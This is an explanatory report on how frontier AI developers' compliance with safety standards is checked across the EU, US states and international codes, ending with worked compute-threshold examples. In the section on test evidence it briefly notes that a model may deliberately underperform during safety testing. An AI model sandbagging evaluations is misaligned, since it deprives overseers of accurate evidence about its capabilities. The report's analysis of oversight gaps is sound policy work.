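# Verifying that frontier AI developers comply with safety standards across jurisdictions

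## What it means to verify a developer's compliance

Verifying compliance means checking whether a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, meets the safety requirements that apply to it. Frontier developers sell the same models in many countries, and the requirements on them come from standards bodies, intergovernmental declarations, EU law, American state laws, national regimes elsewhere and the companies' own published promises. The people who check may be company staff, customers, private auditors, government testing institutes or regulators.

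Definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, on the ground that capability tracks risk more closely than computing power or spending does. Laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and often add a revenue test. A regulator can get a compute figure from a company's records, but a capability ranking requires tests and changes whenever a rival releases a better model.

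Governments have so far built institutions faster than ways to verify compliance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries as of the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss what some governments do without disclosing it.

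### Standards, codes and laws

A standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements or guidance for repeated use. Under the World Trade Organization's definition, reprinted in a trade handbook by ANSI (2022), the American standards institute, compliance with a standard is not mandatory. In trade law, a document that sets mandatory requirements is called a "technical regulation". A law or contract can still require companies to follow a standard.

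A code of practice is tied more closely to one particular law. Providers of general-purpose AI models can use the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A safety framework is a developer's own published document on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

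European law can also give a voluntary standard legal weight. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, which they draft and vote on. The Commission then assesses the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Authorities and courts presume that a company which follows a harmonised standard meets the matching legal requirement. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) notes that a company may ignore the standard and work from the text of the law, but then it doesn't get the presumption. The first standards the Commission requested under the AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as those the Act regulates because of their use. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice fills in the detail.

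No binding international safety standard for frontier AI exists. In this field, the term "international standards" covers voluntary standards from worldwide bodies, declarations that leaders sign, and regional or national rules that bind only within their own jurisdictions. Several governments asked for something firmer in autumn 2026. In September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asking UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Days later, Singapore proposed a treaty to establish global rules, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

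The newest text is looser than either proposal. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. They committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, so the framework is still to come. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". That wording lets each country decide what the standards contain, and it does not oblige Japan, for example, to accept a standard that France has recognised. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not listed as signatories.

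### Who checks, and what the checks are called

The general term for this kind of checking is conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines it as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. An assessment can also show that the requirements are not fulfilled.

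It matters who carries out the check. A first-party check is one the company makes on itself, including through a consultant whose work it controls. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that examines a model before buying access to it. The vocabulary also puts regulators who protect consumers in this group. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An independent auditor may therefore not be impartial, for example if it hopes the developer will renew its contract.

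An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It can produce a measurement without setting a pass mark. An audit is a systematic, independent check of an organisation's claims and practices against criteria set in advance. Certification is an outside body's written confirmation that a product, process or management system meets a standard. A company's own statement that it meets a standard is called a declaration. Accreditation confirms that a certification body is competent and impartial.

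ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, and its *Conformity assessment* page sends applicants to outside bodies. A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, got its certificate from one of those bodies. The certificate offers assurance, but ISO/IEC say it is not by itself a legal guarantee.

### The five links

Verification needs a requirement, evidence, an assessor with access to that evidence, a finding, and a consequence that follows from the finding. If one of these fails, strength in the others does not make up for it. The requirement could be, for example, a developer's promise to test each model before release for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon.

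To apply the promise, a reviewer must first decide what its terms cover. "Each model" could include updates to a model already on sale, and "release" could include use by the company's own engineers. A "test" could be a set of exam questions or a trial in which novices attempt laboratory steps with the model's help. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to proceed. The reviewer can take the framework's text as it stands, turn it into a list of controls and check each one, or turn it into processes and grade their maturity. A control for this promise might be that no version reaches outside users until a named officer has signed the test report. A reviewer can check that in an afternoon, whereas the reviewer and the company could disagree in good faith about whether the company had met the promise as originally worded.

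Even with the wording settled, the test report may be poor evidence. The testers may have lacked the skill to draw out what the model can do. The model may have performed below its ability, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems grow more capable. Published summaries rarely give the precise conditions of a test or let readers tell whether the company softened or left out bad results.

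An assessor needs access to see more than the developer's summary, and developers have the best reason to refuse it in biology. Some already withhold the details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because those details could help an attacker. Without them, an assessor can confirm that a test took place but will struggle to judge whether it covered the right steps. Access usually depends on individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The companies behind the Paris Declaration promised to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but did not settle who decides what is appropriate. With access, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have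 found safety problems in testing before release that developers then addressed.

Someone then has to reach a conclusion and write it down. A launch date puts pressure on the company's own safety staff to narrow the question or sign off early. An outside reviewer has more freedom, but the public may never learn the result. Homewood and colleagues consider options ranging from no disclosure, to a bare acknowledgement that a review took place, to a detailed report with follow-up actions.

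A developer that skipped a promised test may face no consequence even if a review discovers it. In the lightest package that Homewood and colleagues set out, the company acknowledges the review publicly but does not have to delay anything. A developer could follow that package fully, be told by the reviewer that it had broken its promise, release the model on schedule and still truthfully advertise an independent review. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a related complaint from the French safety group CeSIA, which says the Paris text lacks teeth. Law can supply a consequence where a promise has none, as the EU's AI Act does with its powers to investigate and sanction, but a regulator still needs the four earlier links to hold to use such powers.

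### Adherence, adequacy and safety

Arguments about AI companies often fail to separate three questions. A developer answers a charge about one with evidence about another, which leaves the charge unresolved.

| Question | In the biological-weapons example | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence: did the company do what it said? | A test report, dated before release, exists for every model | Whether the test could have caught anything |
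| Adequacy: was what it said good enough? | The test, its pass mark and the planned response would control the risk | Whether the company carried them out |
| Safety: is the model safe? | The model gives no meaningful help to a weapon-maker | Other dangers, and the next version of the model |

Homewood and colleagues use "compliance review" for a check on whether a developer follows its safety framework, and "adequacy review" for a check on whether the framework and its implementation are sufficient. They prefer "review" to "audit" because audits tend to be more formal and compliance audits typically concern legal duties.

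Adherence is the easiest of the three to establish because it concerns the past. In ISO/IEC's terms, verification confirms that a claim is truthful and suits claims about events that have already occurred, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. A developer's claim that it tested a model before release can therefore be verified, but a claim that its safeguards will keep the risk low can at best be validated, however much access the assessor has. Even so, outside checks on adherence were still few in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this partly to most frameworks being new, public information being scarce and the lack of standardised external audits.

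Judging adequacy requires a standard from outside the company's own document, but the available standards are not fixed. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already deployed, so a rival's careless release can loosen a framework even if its text stays the same. The wording of a requirement also matters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. It avoids "risk treatment", the broader term in ISO's general risk-management standard, ISO 31000, which also covers transferring or accepting a risk. Under a requirement only to "treat" the biological risk, a developer might argue that buying insurance was enough.

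Evidence of adherence and adequacy does not prove that a developer is safe. Existing frameworks tend to cover only some kinds of risk, and testing a released model reveals little about whether it could be stolen or what unreleased versions do inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A developer can also break a commitment without endangering anyone, for example by skipping a promised test on a model too weak to help anyone cause harm.

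### Why a model is harder to certify than a lift or a drug

Certifiers of frontier models have much less to test against than lift inspectors or drug regulators do. A lift has a rated load, so an inspector can put that weight in the car and watch the brakes. A drug has a known composition, dose and intended use, and a regulator approves it for that use.

Developers find out what a model can do after training it, rather than building it to a specification, so if a test turns up no dangerous ability, the ability may be absent or the testers may have missed it. Safe limits are equally hard to state. Pouget and colleagues contrast AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million and a laboratory can measure a sample against it. They doubt that the experts writing Europe's standards for high-risk AI can produce similar numbers, because the field is too varied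 and lacks decades of experience with settled product types. Their reasoning applies at least as strongly to frontier models, which are newer still. Developers' own frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The product also keeps changing after release. Developers adjust the model, rewrite the software around it and connect it to new tools, while users find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Conformity assessment already deals with change through surveillance, in which assessors repeat their checks and suspend or withdraw a certificate that no longer holds. Annual visits would be too slow for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep assessments of matters that change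 slowly, such as governance, fresh reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them no longer held.

Much of what an assessor needs is secret, often for good reason. A leak of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would hand the product to a competitor or a hostile state. Reviewers can also leak or misuse what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who spotted a flaw during a cloud security compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One. Other industries manage this danger with document rooms, logs of every file a reviewer opens and strict division of duties, and AI developers can use all of these too. With these precautions, outsiders must take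 the reviewer's conclusion largely on trust, while the reviewer takes some facts on trust from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, the highest of which would require an audit strong enough to rule out serious deception by the developer. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

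## The standards bodies and international codes that apply to frontier AI

Four standards bodies and two intergovernmental processes have produced most of the voluntary safety documents that a frontier developer can cite. Most of these documents cover AI in general or particular uses of it, so anyone checking a developer against them must first work out which parts apply to a general-purpose model.

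### ISO/IEC and its AI subcommittee

ISO and IEC develop AI standards in a joint subcommittee called JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which have equal votes and send experts to draft the standards. According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended its April 2026 meeting, and the United States and China were both represented.

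A member of SC 42 proposes a project, the others vote on whether to start it, and the text then goes through committee drafts and further ballots. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), but a committee can start sooner. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development in July 2026.

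The published standard closest to frontier safety is ISO/IEC 23894, which applies the general risk-management standard ISO 31000 to AI. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a comparison from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an organisation following ISO/IEC 23894 should give top management ultimate responsibility and have a separate body oversee how management handles risk. The organisation should decide in advance how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, and how to treat several risks that occur together. It should also review public information about comparable systems.

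ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance and has no pass/fail criteria. A reviewer can confirm that a developer has written down its risk criteria, but the standard does not specify what probability of a mass-casualty attack is unacceptable. It also predates most work on generative AI. According to a proposal form for a new ISO project on generative AI risks, existing standards, including ISO/IEC 23894, leave gaps, and no standard defines the responsibilities of the many parties involved in a generative system.

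### CEN-CENELEC and the standards for high-risk AI

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, created their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, the committee's chair, Hallensleben (2025), said it had about 200 experts from some 25 countries, with more than 1,000 others working at national level. The experts draft standards by consensus, and the national standards bodies vote on them.

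A finished draft first goes to "enquiry", where national bodies vote and comment, often asking for opposite changes. Pouget and colleagues explain that the drafters can then look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk losing that country's vote, or delete the disputed passage. Deletion helps a text pass, but it can leave part of the Commission's request unaddressed. A formal vote follows, and a "no" can send the text back for redrafting.

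EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this route for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it a harmonised standard in July, but companies gained the presumption of conformity only with the citation. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who must now disprove the conformity of a provider that follows the standard, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

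EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise governance, control a system through its life cycle and keep documentation. It corresponds to Article 17 of the AI Act, which binds providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, for the same purpose. It told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had decided against this because the two texts define "risk" differently and differ on the purpose of the management system. A frontier developer that sells a recruitment tool can use EN 18286 for the tool, but doing so creates no presumption that the underlying model meets the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

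The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* provides for standards on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. But the European Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, in ten areas that include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. MLex reports in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission is holding back standards for general-purpose models until it has tested the Code of Practice.

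The split also follows the supply chain, since in Hallensleben's comparison the Code applies early, to the model, and JTC 21's standards apply late, to the finished application. The AI Office has the final say over the Code, so the detailed rules for models do not depend on a vote among some 25 countries. But the Code lacks the presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards.

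### ETSI on security and NIST on risk

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, grew out of telecommunications, and companies can join it directly. Its main AI security standard, EN 304 223, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. The standard builds on a British government code and has 13 principles, covering everything from secure design to the disposal of data and models. An assessor can check several of these by asking a developer for evidence, such as an inventory of its models and data or records of its security tests before release.

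ETSI EN 304 223 is voluntary. The Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI contributes to the cybersecurity working group of JTC 21, their joint AI committee. A developer that follows the ETSI standard therefore has evidence of good security practice, but no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, write its guidance after public consultation. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides the task into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 companion applies them to generative AI. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out that the framework is voluntary and has no official certification. A customer has only a developer's word that it follows the framework unless someone has separately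 checked.

### Standards written for frontier models

One formal standard specifically for frontier AI is being developed in the United States. ANSI announced the project in June 2026 in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*. INCITS, an accredited American standards developer, is drafting the standard, titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". It will cover the whole risk-management process for dangers such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading developers support, has backed the work. The result would be an American standard, although other countries could later adopt it or take it up at ISO/IEC.

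The SC 42 projects closest to frontier AI concern generative AI, a category that includes small image generators as well as the most capable models. One will offer guidance on identifying and treating generative AI risks (ISO/IEC, 2024). Another, ISO/IEC 42119-8, proposed by Singapore, would standardise benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If SC 42 adopts it, laboratories in different countries could run comparable tests, though they would still need to agree on what result counts as safe. The opening ballot on a broader proposal, ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025), ended in December 2025.

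The Luxembourg data sheet lists a selection of projects from CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21. None of them is written for frontier models, which is consistent with the limits of the Commission's request. NIST has a "Zero Draft" project on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), for which it prepares an early text for a standards body to develop. The project covers AI across sectors, and the Frontier Model Forum supported it in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the US government was negotiating voluntary standards with companies for the release of advanced models.

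### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

Governments, working outside the standards bodies, have also written codes for developers. The G7 published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that build advanced AI, including testing before release, monitoring afterwards, public reporting on capabilities and limits, and investment in security. The code is voluntary, and no inspector checks whether developers follow it.

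The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, introduced a reporting framework in February 2025. Participating companies answer a common questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that year, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, though several of the others do not train frontier models. The shared questions make companies easier to compare but do little to establish whether the answers are true, because each company describes its own conduct and chooses how much detail to give.

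Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories include firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

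It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. Twelve companies had done so by May 2025, three months after the deadline, while the commitments had twenty signatories. The promise to stop is much harder to verify, because the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards suffice. The commitments give no outside body the power to overrule it.

### What company frameworks and formal standards each lack

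The Seoul commitments made company frameworks the main place where frontier developers state what they promise. Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards. They worked from published documents, and the companies may do more internally than they disclose.

| Step | Formal risk-management standards | Company safety frameworks |
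|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Tie criteria to likelihood and severity | Set capability thresholds, usually as scenarios and with little justification |
| Finding risks | Call for a broad search that acknowledges gaps in knowledge | Mostly start from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Analysing risks | Recommend several methods but few specific ones | Rely on model evaluations, sometimes with early signs that trigger deeper tests |
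| Reducing risks | Require a plan, a check that it worked and a decision on the remaining risk | Name concrete safeguards, such as misuse filters and staged release, but rarely explain how the company will implement them |

A verifier's greatest difficulty is connecting test results to a level of risk. Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. A frontier framework might instead require stronger safeguards once a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. A test can suggest that a model has reached that threshold, but the frameworks rarely explain how to turn the score into a probability of an attack, and then into expected harm. Formal standards require a link between evidence and risk, but ISO/IEC 23894 offers no method for establishing it for a frontier model.

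Thresholds are also hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear whether the tiers within one framework stand for equal levels of risk, so a "level 4" for weapons may not represent the same risk as a "level 4" for automated AI research. Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. If two developers report that their models stayed below their "critical" thresholds, a regulator cannot conclude that the models are equally safe.

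Standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the medical-device standard ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the first definition, a company could concentrate on threats to its own business. Most company frameworks leave their definition implicit. OpenAI's framework refers to marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline, and covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irremediable. A review of whether OpenAI followed this framework could therefore omit a severe harm that builds up slowly and can be remedied.

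Some companies' frameworks go beyond formal standards by including channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address, and external testing, which risk-management standards rarely include. Some evaluators also give the model extra software and tools so that the test reflects what users could soon build with it. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine these practices with the formal requirement to justify criteria and record decisions. Such a standard would give reviewers an external basis for judging adequacy.

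### Speed against legitimacy

Supporters of consensus standards value the agreement as much as the document. Hallensleben says standardisation produces technical texts and an invisible consensus among everyone concerned, which gives the texts legitimacy. In JTC 21, that requires agreement between safety and security specialists, large and small firms, and industry and civil society. An agreed standard also gives companies stable requirements to meet, and customers and auditors in many countries can use the same text.

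Some companies find standards more adaptable than legislation. Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia told CEPA that rigid rules such as the AI Act are hard to keep current as AI changes, and that standards gave the firm a structure for managing AI-specific risks.

JTC 21's record weakens the claim about pace. The Commission wanted the committee's standards by 30 April 2025, and the first one arrived more than 14 months late. Frontier developers release several generations of models in the time it takes to produce one such standard. Lawmakers changed the law's timetable, and a draft of the amending regulation from the Council of the European Union (2026) cited the delayed preparation of standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) became law in July, and some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems now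 start in 2027 and 2028.

People close to the work disagree about what caused the delays. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. Hallensleben also points to the unusually wide range of interests, participants who put their own priorities above a timely compromise, and attempts to renegotiate the AI Act through the standards. The cause affects the remedy, because a shortage of experts calls for wider recruitment, whereas difficulty reaching a compromise tempts organisers to shrink the group. In October 2025, the boards of both organisations chose to have a small team of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*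 (2025).

The complaint that standards are too abstract also has support. When the Commission reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Galisai (2026) proposes general standards that define processes and the evidence a company must keep, with separate profiles that set thresholds for each sector. This would suit hospital software better than frontier models, which belong to no single sector, although a profile for each danger, such as cyberattack, might serve the same purpose.

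*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes the choice of forum as a trade-off between responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. In the paper's judgement, a small group of like-minded governments would rate high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a worldwide forum like SC 42 would be the reverse. A group built around the United States and China would fall between them on responsiveness and legitimacy. The paper would assign safety thresholds to the like-minded governments, incident-response plans to the group with China, and shared methods for interpreting models to the worldwide forum. The thresholds, which verifiers need most, would therefore come from the group it rates lowest on legitimacy.

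Developers are exploring a faster way to set standards themselves. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, called for linked national and international frontier standards, with common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. A week later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the three companies planned a body modelled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body would have expertise and could move quickly, but without comparable supervision, the companies would choose the criteria by which others judge them.

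### Who gets to draft

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, has raised the same worry about companies writing their own rules in JTC 21. It complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee, and it wanted the public to see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes.

The European Commission responded by citing a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey is weak evidence of balance. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each person. An "independent" might be a consultant to technology companies, and the campaigners want such ties disclosed. CEN and CENELEC also do not pay the experts, so people with wealthy employers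 can afford to attend more meetings.

Civil society holds some influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the draft on risk management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants to ANEC average €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, an EU advisory committee, calls for more funding and simpler access for such groups. The Commission considers industry's central role reasonable because the work needs technical skill and companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Both points are fair, but the same companies benefit from requirements that are easy to meet.

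Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or whom they work for, without consent. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, welcomed the Commission's cooperation but found that important questions about transparency remained. EU judges ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law, as EN 18286 has since its citation. The judges did not decide whether the right extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it does not, in which case outsiders could not find out who argued for each clause of the standard.

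## Which laws reach a developer that operates across borders

Most of the standards and codes described so far are voluntary. Whether a law applies to a frontier developer depends on where it offers its models, how much compute it used to train them and, in the United States, its revenue. The location of its head office matters much less.

### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the usual ways to supply a model, such as a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or an API that customers' software can call. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts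 a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A developer outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative there by written mandate. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, can ask for a copy of the mandate, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

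EU law can reach a developer that does not sell in the EU itself. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a Brazilian software firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Europe. The Commission treats the developer as the model's provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it has, the Brazilian firm becomes the provider.

Heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this category once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate compute before the main training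 run begins, so a notice can be due months before there is a product.

The provider can argue in its notice that the model lacks such capabilities despite its compute, for example by citing benchmark forecasts. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards them as managing a systemic risk that still exists.

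A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission considers whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it does if the modification used more than one third of the original training compute. If the original model took 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold is 4×10^25 FLOP. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must instead use one third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, so in this example a developer that keeps its compute secret can lower its customers' threshold by a factor of twelve.

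Few modifications are that large today, but anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model that much takes on the full systemic-risk duties. The rule of thumb works less well for small, harmful changes. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model may take very little compute, so the AI Office would have to consider more broadly whether the systemic risk has changed.

### California, New York and Illinois

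California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share two thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

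Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and, in Illinois, hire an outside auditor each year. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties in Illinois don't start until 2028.

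These laws also apply to developers based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) interprets them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which means every major developer in the world. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to register, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. They must file a statement of their owners and contacts and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state.

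The revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that raises $3 billion and earns $100 million faces only the lighter duties, even if it has the most capable model in the world. Counting the revenue of "affiliates" might close part of this gap. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that the term could include major investors, in which case their revenue would count towards the start-up's total.

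### Calculating training compute

A common estimate for language models is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, the model is trained on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

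Suppose a fictional developer trains a model with 4×10^11 active parameters on 5×10^13 tokens:

6 × (4×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 1.2×10^26 FLOP

The result exceeds both the EU and the state thresholds. Half the tokens would give a total of 6×10^25, which exceeds only the EU threshold.

The Commission's formula counts all of a model's parameters because it is meant for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. If the fictional model had 4×10^12 parameters but used only a tenth of them for each token, its compute would still be 1.2×10^26 FLOP, but putting the total into the formula would give a figure ten times too high.

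Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California also counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications after the original run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on the attempts according to how well they went. Suppose the 6×10^25 FLOP model generates 1.5×10^13 tokens of attempts. Training on them at 6N FLOP per token adds 3.6×10^25 FLOP, for a total of 9.6×10^25, just under the state threshold. Generating the attempts takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 1.2×10^25 FLOP. If that is included, the total rises to 1.08×10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

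Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that they later discard. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. The state definition includes "reinforcement learning" but doesn't list what to count or leave out. It is most naturally read as including compute used for generation, but a developer just under the threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

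The Commission also accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. A provider could report 8×10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04×10^25 to train and so belonged in the systemic-risk category.

A verifier can also check the reported compute figure against hardware records. Compute equals the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, a 1.2×10^26 FLOP run needs about 35,000 chips for 100 days. If the developer reports a much smaller figure, its cloud bills and data-centre logs should show fewer chips or a shorter run.

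### One developer under four laws

Suppose the fictional developer is based in Canada, had $2 billion in revenue last year and sells in the EU and all three states. The table shows which duties it would have for each model once all the state provisions are in force.

| Model | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10^26 FLOP, sold through an API | Notification, authorised representative, documentation, and systemic-risk duties on testing, mitigation, incidents and security | Safety framework, release reports and incident reports in all three; registration in New York and Illinois; annual audit in Illinois |
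| 6×10^25 FLOP, sold through an API | The same | No frontier-model duties for this model |
| 1.2×10^26 FLOP, open-weight release | The same, with no open-source exemption | The same as for the API model |
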